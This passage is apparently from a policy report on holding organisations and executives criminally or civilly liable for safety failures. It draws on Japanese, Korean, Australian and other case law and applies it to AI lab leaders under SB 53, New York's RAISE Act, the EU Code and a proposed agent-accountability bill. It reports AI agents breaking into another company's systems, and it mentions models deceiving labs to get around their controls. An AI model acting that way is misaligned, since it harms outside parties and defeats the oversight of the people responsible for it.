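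Japan's best-known example concerns Okawa Elementary School in the city of Ishinomaki. After the earthquake of 11 March 2011, pupils and teachers waited in the playground for more than 40 minutes, then set off towards higher ground near a bridge instead of climbing the hill behind the school. A tsunami that had come up the river killed 74 children and ten staff. The families of 23 of the children sued the city and the prefecture. *不法行為における「組織過失」の位置づけ* (Ito 伊藤, 2022) traces how the reasoning changed on appeal.

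The trial court blamed individual teachers for their decisions on the day. It found no earlier negligence, because before the earthquake the staff could not have foreseen a specific danger to the school. The High Court instead held that by 30 April 2010 the principal, his deputy and the head of academic affairs should have revised the school's emergency manual to name a safe place beyond the playground and a route to it. The city's board of education should have checked the manual and had it corrected. A 2004 report on an expected earthquake had given them enough warning. The court also found that the children would have lived if the manual had named a suitable place and route. In October 2019 the Supreme Court dismissed the defendants' appeal.

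Lawyers call this "organisational negligence", because the court judged the school's managers and the board as people who should have worked together. Ito quotes critics who object that the decision still depends on whether particular officials could have foreseen the tsunami, and that the High Court used hindsight and came close to imposing liability without fault. Ito answers that an organisation's failure is more than the failures of its members, and that this approach suits cases where it would be inappropriate to make individuals pay. Under the statute the families relied on, the city and the prefecture pay the compensation, so a finding of negligence does not financially ruin individual staff, such as a deputy head teacher.

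The approach fits the facts at Okawa well, since the manual needed work from several people and none of them could have protected the children alone. But Okawa was a civil case for compensation, and a criminal court could not use the approach to imprison the principal without proving his own guilt.

Australian lawyers have gone further and asked how a company can have a state of mind. The legal scholar Elise Bant argues that a company's intentions and knowledge appear in the systems it adopts and keeps using, a theory she calls "systems intentionality". If a bank's software charges dead customers for advice year after year and the bank keeps using it, a court can infer that the bank means to charge them, even if no single manager decided to. Australia's federal Criminal Code already took a similar approach, letting prosecutors prove a company's fault by showing that its culture encouraged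 or tolerated the offence.

In 2024 two judges of Australia's High Court drew on Bant's theory in a case about Captain Cook College, which enrolled students who paid with government loans. The college had phoned new students to confirm that they wanted the course, and had withdrawn inactive students before they became liable for the debt. It dropped both safeguards while its income was falling, and many unsuitable students ended up in debt for courses they did not use. The court upheld a finding that the college had acted unconscionably. Dropping the safeguards was strong evidence of what the college was prepared to accept.

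The theory should apply well to AI labs, because they write down their safety frameworks and the conditions for releasing a model. If a lab removed one of those conditions shortly before a profitable launch, a court could infer a good deal about the lab's intentions without needing an incriminating email. The court would still need to know why the lab made the change, since it may have dropped a test because a better one had replaced it.

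The strongest objection to holding only the organisation responsible is that shareholders or taxpayers pay while the people who made the decisions keep their jobs. But the law can hold both the organisation and its executives responsible. The court in the college case also held the college's former acting head liable for his knowing part in its conduct, and South Korea punishes both the company and its head. This combination seems best for AI labs. A company can be held liable for failures that no one person caused, and a court can reserve prison for an executive who had the power to prevent the harm and good reason to use it.

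| Route | What the prosecutor or claimant must prove | Who answers | Penalty or payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan: Article 211 | A negligent failure that caused a foreseeable and avoidable death or injury | Individuals only | Up to five years in prison or a fine of up to ¥1 million |
| South Korea: Serious Accidents Punishment Act | A breach of the statutory safety duties that caused a death | The head of the business, and the company | For the head, at least one year in prison, a fine of up to 1 billion won, or both; for the company, a fine of up to 5 billion won |
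| United States: responsible corporate officer doctrine | An offence under certain statutes, and the officer's authority to prevent or correct it | The officer, and often the company | For a first food or drug offence, up to one year in prison and a fine |
| Delaware: oversight duty | Bad faith in failing to set up a reporting system or in ignoring its warnings | Directors and officers, often through insurers | Damages, which go to the company |
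| United Kingdom: 2007 Act | A gross management failure that caused a death, with senior management playing a substantial part | The organisation only | An unlimited fine |
| United Kingdom: Section 37 | A safety offence by the company, with the officer's consent, connivance or neglect | The officer, as well as the company | Up to two years in prison and an unlimited fine |
| Australia: officers' due diligence | A failure to take reasonable steps on safety, even if nobody is hurt | The officer | A fine, or prison for reckless breaches |
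| Japan: organisational negligence | A failure by people who should have worked together, which caused the harm | The public body | Compensation, which goes to the victims |
| Australia: systems intentionality | The company's state of mind, as its systems reveal it | The company | Depends on the law the company broke |

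## Whether punishing executives makes organisations safer

People defend imprisoning executives partly as just punishment and partly as a way to prevent harm. Only the second claim is empirical, and the evidence on it is limited so far.

### Why fines may not be enough

When a court fines a company, the shareholders pay, and the executive who cut the safety budget may already have received a bonus for it. The fines are also often small. In final judgments under South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act up to June 2026, companies paid an average of 98 million won (about $73,000), which Jang puts at roughly 2% of the maximum.

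Raising fines deters companies only up to the amount they can pay, as the law professor John Coffee explained in his 1981 article "No Soul to Damn: No Body to Kick". To deter a breach, a fine must exceed the gain from the breach divided by the chance of punishment. If a company saves $10 million by skipping a precaution and has a one-in-four chance of being caught, the fine must be more than $40 million. A company worth $20 million cannot pay that, so threatening it with a larger fine does not add to the deterrent. The problem is worst for rare, enormous accidents, which can cost far more than the company owns.

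The threat of prison avoids this limit, and it falls on the person who sets the budget. An executive who might go to jail has a reason to pay for safety and to want to hear bad news early. Some Korean companies seem to have reacted this way. *CEO 처벌 커지자 달라진 기업…안전 예산, R&D보다 빨리 늘었다* (이데일리, 2026) reports that safety budgets have grown faster than R&D budgets, after years when many companies spent more on lawyers and compensation than on prevention.

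Park and Hahn (2024), in *Can the Serious Accidents Punishment Act Reduce Serious Accidents?*, use game theory to show that harsher liability for executives may not reduce accidents, and that the effect depends partly on how much control executives have over their workers. An executive can spend more on safety by buying guards for every machine, for example, but workers in a hurry may still take them off.

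### Deaths before and after the Korean Act

South Korea is the best place to look for an effect, because the Act came into force on a single day in January 2022 and directly threatened the head of the business with punishment. The labour ministry's long-running count of fatal accidents was 969 in 2016 and 882 in 2020, according to Asia Business Daily's *"Industrial Accident Deaths 1000→500"… Government Fails to Reduce Even by 200*. There were 828 deaths in 2021, 874 in the Act's first year, 812 in 2023 and 827 in 2024. By that count, deaths barely changed after the Act came into force.

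The ministry also has a newer count, which leaves out accidents where the employer clearly broke no rule. Xinhua's *S. Korea's industrial accident deaths hit record low in January-September* (2026) gives the totals for the first nine months of each year as 510 in 2022, 459 in 2023, 443 in 2024, 457 in 2025 and 366 in 2026. These look more encouraging, but the series begins in the year the Act took effect, so it has no earlier figures for comparison. Kyunghyang Shinmun reported that the government was reluctant to credit the Act when the full-year figure fell from 644 in 2022 to 598 in 2023.

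Deaths had also been falling for a long time. *Challengeable Legislation Against Fatal Occupational Accidents in Republic of Korea* lists 1,476 deaths in 2000, and its yearly figures fall by an average of nearly 3% a year from then to 2021. On the newer count, deaths fell by between 3% and 4% a year from 2022 to 2025, so the earlier trend could explain most of the improvement.

The 20% drop in 2026 is too large for that explanation, but it came four years after the Act. Xinhua attributes it to stricter government inspections and more safety work by companies. Most of the drop was in construction, where deaths fell by 28.6%. The industry had been through a slump, which leaves fewer building sites where workers can fall. Deaths in manufacturing rose by 10.9%, partly because a factory fire in March killed 14 workers.

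A controlled comparison can remove some of these complications. At first the Act covered only enterprises with at least 50 employees and construction projects worth more than 5 billion won. In the *American Journal of Industrial Medicine*, Park, Woo and Lee used this limit to compare covered and uncovered enterprises from 2017 to 2023. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the uncovered group from the change in the covered group. If the death rate fell by 1.0 in the covered group and 0.6 in the other, the estimated effect of the Act would be a fall of 0.4. The estimate is valid only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the Act.

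There was no statistically significant national reduction in injuries or deaths. Rates of occupational disease fell significantly in construction, but many such diseases take years to develop, so it is hard to see how the Act could have prevented them so quickly.

This is the closest thing to a controlled study of executive liability for safety, but it cannot show conclusively whether such liability works. It covers only two years under the Act, and Korean courts convicted nobody under the Act until April 2023. Deaths are rare enough that the study could easily have missed a modest improvement. Smaller enterprises also knew that the Act would apply to them from 2024, and any that prepared early would have reduced the measured difference between the groups.

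Other figures don't show a clear benefit either. In August 2025 the head of South Korea's National Assembly Research Service said that deaths had fallen significantly only at workplaces with 5 to 49 employees, according to Asia Business Daily's *Director Lee*. If fear of prosecution were the main cause of that fall, deaths should have fallen first at larger workplaces, whose bosses had been liable for longest. At the 20 largest builders, 33 workers died in 2022, 28 in 2023 and 35 in 2024, according to ministry data on the website of the law firm Daeryun.

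### A severe penalty that courts rarely impose

The Act may have had little effect because personal liability does not deter, or because Korean executives did not expect to face it. The court record makes the second explanation plausible. By June 2026, trial courts had sentenced 107 defendants to prison under the Act and suspended 98 of those sentences. Only five of the 16 district courts that had decided such cases had jailed anyone. Jang reports that three of the 85 managers whose convictions were final went to prison.

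In the 2025 survey by the National Assembly Research Service, 917 of 1,252 cases were still under investigation. Courts had acquitted 10.7% of defendants, compared with 3.1% in criminal cases generally, and suspended 85.7% of sentences, compared with 36.5%. The comparison is rough, because company heads are more likely than most defendants to have a clean record and the money to settle with bereaved families. An executive who knew these figures would still not expect to go to prison.

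The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, that the certainty of being caught deters crime much more than the severity of the sentence. South Korea has combined a severe maximum penalty with slow and uncertain enforcement, so its experience is a poor test of how well reliable enforcement would deter. Longer sentences alone may not change much. In September 2026 the Supreme Court's sentencing commission considered draft guidelines with a normal range of 18 months to four years for a fatal accident and up to 15 years in the worst cases, but these would not reduce the backlog of investigations.

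The evidence for inspections is better. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 Californian workplaces that the state had randomly selected for inspection with 409 similar ones it had not selected. Inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs. The study did not test the threat of punishing executives, but a government with limited money would do better to hire inspectors first. Inspections also strengthen later prosecutions, as the fire authority's repeated notices did in the Hotel New Japan case.

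### Judging in hindsight

Punishment deters carelessness only if courts can tell careless executives from unlucky ones. Psychologists have good evidence that people find this difficult once they know an accident has happened.

In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who did not know the outcome gave the British a 34% chance of winning. Those told that the British had won estimated that a British victory would have seemed 57% likely beforehand.

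Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski applied this to legal liability in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). In their case, winter debris could jam against a city's drawbridge and flood nearby property unless the city paid an operator to watch the river and raise the bridge in time. Participants learned what the operator would cost and how much damage a flood would do. The city was supposed to hire the operator if the chance of a flood in a year was above 10%.

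One group considered the evidence at an imaginary hearing before any flood and decided whether the city should hire the operator. A second group considered the same evidence at an imaginary trial, held after the city had hired no one and a flood had come, and decided whether the city had been negligent. A third group had the same trial, but with a warning about hindsight and an instruction to think about how events could have turned out differently.

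Only 24% of the first group thought the precaution was necessary, but 57% of the second group found the city negligent for not taking it. The second group also gave higher estimates of the flood's likelihood. The warning made no significant difference to the third group. So most of the second group judged the city negligent for a decision that three-quarters of the first group would have made in the city's position.

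Not all of this change is a mistake, because an accident can be evidence that a risk was high. Suppose that, before the flood, the annual risk was equally likely to be 5% or 20%, giving a best estimate of 12.5%. After one flood, the higher figure is four times as likely as the lower one, and the estimate rises to 17%. But the city did not have this evidence when it made its decision, and negligence depends on what it could have known then.

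Hindsight also affects how people judge industrial safety cases. In *Juror Judgments in Civil Cases*, Reid Hastie, David Schkade and John Payne (1999) gave people a case about a railway running trains on a dangerous stretch of mountain track. In the group told of no accident, about a third thought the railway should have to stop running trains there. In another group, told that a train had derailed, about two-thirds thought the railway should pay punitive damages.

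Japanese executives accused of negligence face professional judges, because the country's mixed panels of judges and citizens do not try such cases. This may reduce hindsight bias only a little. *Inside the Judicial Mind* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2001) tested 167 American federal magistrate judges and found that knowing how an appeal had ended strongly affected which result they thought had been most likely. In later experiments, however, knowing that a search had uncovered evidence made little difference to whether judges thought the police had good enough grounds for it. The large body of case law on that question may have kept their attention on what the police knew at the time.

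The same approach should help in cases against executives. A judge who asks whether a disaster was foreseeable will find it hard to ignore the fact that it happened. It is safer to ask what warnings had reached the executive by a certain date, what the rules required, and what competent competitors were doing. The acquittals in the JR West and TEPCO cases suggest that judges who ask such questions can resist hindsight, even after terrible accidents.

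### People who fear prosecution stop talking

Accident investigators also object to criminal penalties, because they need witnesses to describe their own mistakes, and a witness who might go to prison has good reason to refuse.

In August 1985, Japan Air Lines flight 123, a Boeing 747, crashed into a mountain in Gunma Prefecture, killing 520 people. Boeing technicians had badly repaired its rear pressure bulkhead, the wall that holds in cabin pressure, after an accident in 1978. Japanese prosecutors asked the US Department of Justice for help in questioning the maintenance staff. *Criminal Issues in Administrative and Supervisory Liability* (Ikda, 1993) records that the Boeing staff refused, citing their constitutional right not to incriminate themselves. The prosecutors charged nobody at Boeing, the airline or the transport ministry.

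Investigators could still establish the physical cause from the wreckage. But they could not learn from it why trained technicians had done the repair wrongly, or whether anyone had pressured them, which are the most important questions for judging managers. The threat of prosecution kept the witnesses from talking, and nobody was convicted.

Japanese doctors had a longer argument about this. In 1999, the year of the Yokohama patient mix-up, nurses at Hiroo Hospital in Tokyo killed a patient by putting antiseptic into her drip. *Should Medical Errors Be Judged by the Criminal Court?* (Higuchi, 2012) counts 20 reports of medical accidents to the police in 1999 and 199 in 2004. A former prosecutor found 137 criminal cases about medical care in the 50 years after the war, and 79 between 1999 and 2004.

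The case that turned many doctors against prosecution began at Ono Hospital in Fukushima Prefecture, where a woman died of bleeding after a caesarean section in December 2004. The prefecture set up an investigation. According to *Accident or Crime?* (Sawa, 2009), officials wanted the report to assume negligence so that the hospital's liability insurance would pay the family. The prefecture published the report and apologised, newspapers reported malpractice, and the police began to investigate. In February 2006 they arrested the obstetrician and held him for about a month. A court acquitted him in August 2008.

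Nearly 100 medical organisations protested. Anyone who writes such a report in future will worry that words meant to help the family could get a colleague arrested. Sawa also blames the arrest for experienced obstetricians leaving hospitals, but this part of the argument is weaker. By Sawa's own figures, 46% of the places that delivered babies already had only one doctor in 2005, so the shortage began before the arrest.

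Higuchi opposes routine prosecution but accepts that it has had some benefits. The police can help patients who could not get the truth from a powerful hospital, and the risk of punishment discourages doctors from falsifying records. He also cites the American legal scholar Robert Leflar, who argues that prosecutors stepped in because Japan had no other effective way to hold doctors to account, and that a few famous cases forced the health ministry and the profession to act. But Higuchi says that a criminal trial focuses on individual guilt and can miss the rest of what happened. He adds that it makes colleagues distrust each other and leaves technical questions to police officers who are not experts.

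### Protecting reports and punishing gross failures

Investigators and prosecutors can both do their jobs if the law separates them. In 2008 Japan's health ministry drafted a bill under which committees of medical and other experts would have examined deaths first. The committees would have notified the police only in serious cases, such as suspected intentional killing, treatment far below the normal standard, destroyed or altered evidence, or repeated accidents. Prosecutors would have had to prove gross negligence. The justice ministry and the police agency supported the plan, but some doctors thought "gross" was too vague and feared that the committees would become another way for cases to reach the police. The bill never passed. In 2015 Japan introduced a more modest system for hospitals to investigate and report unexpected deaths.

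Denmark passed an aviation law in 2001 that kept reports from pilots and air traffic controllers confidential and protected the people who made them from punishment. The protection did not cover accidents, sabotage or gross negligence. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by an international working group on aviation safety, says that reports from Danish air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The increase does not prove that flying became safer, but managers need to know about problems before they can fix them.

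The United States also gives accident investigators priority. Sawa notes that the National Transportation Safety Board takes precedence over the FBI unless there is reason to suspect an intentional crime. Some countries go further and bar other uses of an air accident report, except for its factual information.

These examples answer much of the objection, especially for charges against executives. Most people who report mistakes are pilots, nurses and engineers, and a law could protect them while still allowing their chief executive to be prosecuted. But an executive who fears prosecution could still tell staff to stop writing things down or to send every test result through a lawyer. A good law would therefore punish concealment more severely than an honest mistake. At an AI lab, for instance, it should protect an engineer who reports accidentally giving a model too much access and punish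 a manager who deletes that report.

### Small firms and large firms

Critics also complain that courts convict people who own and run small firms while the heads of large ones go free. When Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of JR West's former presidents, the retired judge Hiroshi Yasuhara said that the higher corporate officials are, the harder it is to hold them criminally responsible. Yasuhara, whose remark appeared in Japan Today, was advising people who had lost relatives in bus and train accidents.

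The leading Japanese cases fit this description. Courts convicted the people who ran two hotels, a cabaret and a small bus company, but acquitted the presidents of JR West and the executives of TEPCO. These cases are few, though, and not a fair sample. Citizens' panels forced the JR West and TEPCO trials after prosecutors had judged the cases too weak, so acquittals were more likely.

In South Korea, a large number of convictions at small firms would not by itself show bias, because most fatal accidents happen in small workplaces. The union federation KCTU's *중대재해처벌법 50인(억)미만 사업장 적용유예 연장 반대 의견서* (민주노총, 2023) uses government data to show that workplaces with fewer than 50 people had 7,138 of the 9,380 accident deaths between 2013 and 2022, or 76%. On the newer count, their share was 61% in the first nine months of 2026. The courts' figures do not separate defendants by company size, so they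 cannot show whether small-firm owners are convicted more often than their share of deaths would predict.

Courts have also convicted executives of large firms. Five workers have died at the steelmaker SeAH Besteel's plant in Gunsan since the Act took effect. In November 2026 a court gave both the former chief executive and the former plant manager two years in prison, suspended for three years, as Kim (김, 2026) reports in *10개월간 노동자 4명 숨진 세아베스틸 전 대표 ‘집유’…중대재해책임처벌 실효성 논란*. The former head of SPL, a large bakery company, also received a suspended sentence after a machine killed a young worker in 2022. But prosecutors cleared the chairman of SPC, the bigger food group to which SPL belongs. Dividing a business into subsidiaries can therefore protect the person at the top, even when the law aims at the head of the business.

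Yasuhara's observation is largely right, though the cause is the legal test and not simply deference to powerful people. The owner of a small hotel hears about a broken fire door directly, but the president of a railway may never hear about a dangerous curve. Any test based on what the defendant knew about a particular danger will therefore favour the heads of large organisations. American courts avoided this in the case of the Acme Markets president by asking about his authority instead. In the JR West derailment, Funayama blames the safety director for having no system that brought him reports of dangerous curves, and this approach would also reduce the imbalance.

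### Paperwork, scapegoats and insurance

Executives can also respond to the threat of prison by protecting themselves instead of their workers. Asia Business Daily's *Busy Preparing 'Bulletproof Documents' for the Boss* reports that shortly after the Korean Act took effect, a worker complained that everyone on site was busy preparing such documents. This paperwork leaves safety managers less time to look for hazards. Records are still useful when they show what people actually did, so the best defence against paper compliance is for inspectors to compare the records with what happens in the factory.

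Another response is to appoint someone to take the blame. The criminologist John Braithwaite interviewed drug company executives for *Corporate Crime in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (1984) and heard about companies with a "vice-president responsible for going to jail", who accepted the risk for a time and was then rewarded with a safer post. The Taiyo store's president did something similar when he registered a maintenance worker as fire manager, though he offered no reward.

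In the Aricell case, the Supreme Court of Korea made it harder for the head of a company to shift liability to a safety chief. Choi explains that judges must look at how far the head still instructs, supervises and approves the safety chief's work when deciding whether the chief has enough authority to share the head's liability. Junior staff can still be punished, and the trial court in that case also gave three other staff with safety duties prison terms of one to two years. Some of them may have deserved it, but a court should ask what each could have changed without the head's permission.

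Insurance also weakens personal liability, though less visibly. Companies buy cover for their directors and officers, and often promise to reimburse their legal costs and damages. Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner found only 13 American cases in 25 years in which outside directors, who have no executive job at the company, had paid damages or legal costs themselves (*Outside Director Liability*, 2006). Delaware law lets a company reimburse an officer's criminal fine if the officer acted in good faith and had no reasonable cause to think the conduct was unlawful. An officer convicted under the responsible corporate officer doctrine might well qualify.

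Some financial protection for executives is reasonable, since few sensible people would run a hazardous business if one lawsuit could take their home. An insurer may also demand better safety before it agrees to cover a company. But if the company pays the lawyers and the fine, and the court suspends the prison sentence, a convicted executive loses little except reputation and perhaps a job. New Zealand and the Australian state of New South Wales have partly addressed this by banning insurance against fines for safety offences. Executives there can still insure their legal defence, which protects the innocent, but they must pay the fine themselves.

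## What current rules, promises and bills demand of AI lab leaders

California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law on the most capable AI models. All three laws require labs to organise for safety, and all three fine only the company if it fails. Working out an executive's personal duties requires combining these laws with the labs' own promises and with older law not written with AI in mind.

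### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, how it reviews its safeguards before releasing the model or using it widely in-house, and how it stops thieves from copying an unreleased model. It must also describe the internal governance that ensures staff do all this.

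South Korea's list of nine tasks is similar, but the Korean law requires the head of the business to provide a safety budget and give safety managers real authority. SB 53 lets each lab decide most of what goes into its framework, so a lab could publish one with weak safeguards and still comply. But a lab that violates its own framework now also violates the law.

The Act is about catastrophes, single incidents in which a model helps to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. Labs must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. If an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, broke into another company's network and nobody was hurt, the lab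 would have to report it only if the damage was enormous or the model had also deceived the lab to get around its controls in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company with these duties. The Act sets no penalty for individual officers.

California's law makes it harder for officers to plead ignorance. Large labs must give safety staff an anonymous way to report dangers, and share those reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. JR West's presidents won their case partly because information about particular curves never reached them. The head of a Californian lab would find that defence much harder to make if staff had used this channel.

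New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden labs to release a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required labs to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law, and the amended Act dropped the ban. Labs will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Penalties again fall on the company, with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

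The loss of the ban matters more than the smaller penalties. The ban would have set a state standard for releasing models, close to the test for ordinary negligence. Without it, neither state specifies when a lab must hold a model back.

### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such a risk. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

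The Act gives little detail on how a lab should organise itself. That detail is in a Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a lab that follows the code has a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. A lab that doesn't sign must still comply by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

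In that chapter, the eighth commitment comes closer to the safety-system duty in the Japanese cases than anything else in AI law. It asks a lab to assign four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk, and it describes an arrangement that counts as enough:

- a committee of the board, or another suitably independent body, oversees how the lab handles the risk;
- the executives who run research or products own the risks their work creates;
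- another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors this work, and must not also run research or products;
- an internal auditor or someone similar checks the whole arrangement and reports to the overseers.

Management must also see that these people have suitable staff, money, information and computing power. The lab should let employees challenge decisions about risk, and its incentives should discourage excessive risk-taking.

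The president of the Taiyo department store could not have met this commitment by registering a maintenance worker as fire manager. But neither the Code nor the Act punishes the executive named as responsible. If an executive withholds safety funding, the Commission can fine only the lab.

The chart could still matter in an ordinary criminal case, since most European countries punish people who cause death by negligence. The Japanese courts had to work out which official was responsible for the beach at Akashi, but a lab that has followed the eighth commitment has already recorded who was responsible. The chart is fairer to junior staff because it ties responsibility for a risk to the executives who create it. It also gives an executive a basis for relying on colleagues, provided those colleagues actually have the resources needed for the duties it assigns them.

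### Frameworks and the White House accord

Labs had published safety frameworks before any law required them, and some identify who decides. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision on release and accepts the remaining risk, after advice from an internal safety group. The board can reverse the decision. Anthropic's policy has long included a Responsible Scaling Officer to ensure the company follows it. A court asking who had the power to stop a release would probably begin with these documents.

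On 29 September 2026, the heads of several large AI companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. They agreed to let independent auditors assess whether their systems work as intended, and to make sure their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that the companies would develop robust internal controls. The signatories also promised that boards of directors would oversee safety.

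It carries no penalty. President Trump called it "morally binding" and, according to The Straits Times, was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools. Andy Kim, the senior Democrat on a Senate subcommittee that held a hearing on rogue AI the next day, said there was a growing understanding that voluntary commitments would not be enough. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) quotes him as wanting to ensure that they "are not just empty declarations".

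One signatory's promise may have more legal effect than the accord's wording suggests. If a Delaware company publicly promises board oversight of safety and its directors then go a year without asking for a safety report, they will struggle to show the good faith that their oversight duty requires.

### How a promise becomes evidence

In an American negligence case, the jury decides what a reasonably careful company would have done. The company's own rules can help the claimant by showing that the company knew of the danger and thought the precaution practicable. Courts have disagreed for more than a century about whether to allow such evidence. In 1898, in *Fonda v. St. Paul City Railway*, the Supreme Court of Minnesota refused to let a streetcar company's private rules fix its duty to the public, reasoning that this would leave businesses worse off for writing more careful rules. Massachusetts'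 highest court allowed such evidence in 1904 in *Stevens v. Boston Elevated Railway*, where a driver had ignored the company's rule about sounding his gong. Most American courts today let the jury hear about such rules but do not treat a breach as automatic proof of negligence.

Industry-wide promises can also show what is normal. The Nagano court judged the Karuizawa bus company by what its competitors did for new drivers. If most leading labs have agreed to independent audits, the head of a lab without one can hardly argue that nobody could have expected it.

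However, meeting the industry's standard is not a complete defence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug owners supplied radios then, but the federal appeal court still held the owner liable, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. That was a civil case about cargo. The Japanese courts were much more forgiving in the criminal trials of railway presidents, whom they judged by what other railways had done. Following industry practice is likewise likely to protect an AI executive better against a criminal charge than it protects the company against a lawsuit.

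Breaking a promise can also violate consumer protection law. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that this power and state negligence law could both hold AI companies to account.

The Minnesota court's worry applies strongly to AI. A lab that promised ten tests and ran nine may look worse in court than one that promised three and ran all three, even though the first lab was more careful. Lawyers will then advise labs to promise less. SB 53 stops large labs from avoiding the problem by publishing nothing, but a lab can still replace a named test with "we will consider appropriate measures."

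American law deals with a similar problem when a company improves a product after an accident. The claimant generally cannot use the improvement to prove earlier negligence, because companies might otherwise leave the danger in place. Giving safety promises the same protection would go too far, since a lab could then advertise its caution and abandon it without consequence. A better approach is to use a broken promise mainly as evidence of what the executive knew and could have done, and to give the lab credit for keeping promises that go beyond its competitors'. The EU already does something like this, since the Commission must take into account a lab's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine.

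### The hacking law and the Hawley–Murphy bill

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, which raised the question of who had committed a crime. The obvious law to apply is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal statute against hacking. Ohm told the senators that reports on the incident would read like an indictment with a confession attached if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee".

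But no employee had told the agents to do it. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the statute as it stands. Another lawyer, Elimu Kajunju, thinks only the first company to have such an incident could say it did not know. After a second, third or fourth incident, he argues, a company knows what its agents can do.

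Kajunju's argument concerns knowing that agents sometimes break into networks, but this statute requires knowing that one of them is inside a particular network without permission. The JR West prosecution failed for a similar reason, since knowing that drivers make mistakes did not amount to knowing which curve was dangerous. Repeated incidents are much better evidence of negligence, which requires only that the harm was foreseeable. Law360's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents A 'Warning Shot' For Cos. Everywhere* predicts that people will come to see such incidents as foreseeable and will expect companies using advanced agents to have reasonable protections.

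The statute lets victims of hacking sue, but it expressly excludes claims for the negligent design of software. In California, at least, a defendant can no longer argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, as Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) notes.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to close these gaps with an AI Agent Accountability Act. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), the bill would amend the hacking law to make a developer civilly and criminally liable if it both failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place and knew or should have known that its agent could hack. An agent's operator would be liable for knowingly letting it cause damage recklessly. The federal and state attorneys general could bring cases.

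The second condition for developers would seldom be disputed, because it concerns only what the agent can do, and the leading labs routinely test their models for hacking ability. Most cases would therefore depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. Unless Congress adds a list of reasonable safeguards, courts would probably use the labs' frameworks, the White House accord and the EU's Code to decide, so voluntary promises would end up defining a crime.

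"Should have known" is also a negligence standard, although Roll Call reports that Hawley described his plan as making firms liable for reckless design. Recklessness normally means that the defendant was aware of the risk and went ahead anyway. The difference matters far more for prison sentences than for damages. Japan's Article 211 punishes negligence with prison, but only when someone has died or been injured. Under the bill, however, an American engineer or executive could be convicted for carelessly failing to prevent a break-in that hurt nobody. It would be better to keep negligence for the civil claims and require recklessness for the crime.

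The bill might not reach executives, though Murphy has said they could even go to jail. It lists developers and operators as liable, and the developer of a large model is a company. To imprison a chief executive, prosecutors would have to show that the executive personally committed or joined in the offence, or persuade a court to extend the responsible corporate officer doctrine well beyond food, medicines and pollution. Congress could remove the doubt by adopting a rule like Britain's Section 37, which makes an officer guilty too if the company's offence happened with their consent or through their neglect.

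The senators announced the bill on 1 October 2026, according to Hawley's press release, which Targeted News Service carried. Accounts differ on whether they formally introduced it then. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* describes plans to introduce it, while Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026) reports it as introduced. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse if it is still pending when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

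### Two other bills

The CLAIM Act is a draft bill by Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. That would help people who never used the product and have no contract with the lab, such as the owner of a hacked website. The bill concerns damages, and Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* also describes developers as the ones who would pay. It would affect executives through the company's finances.

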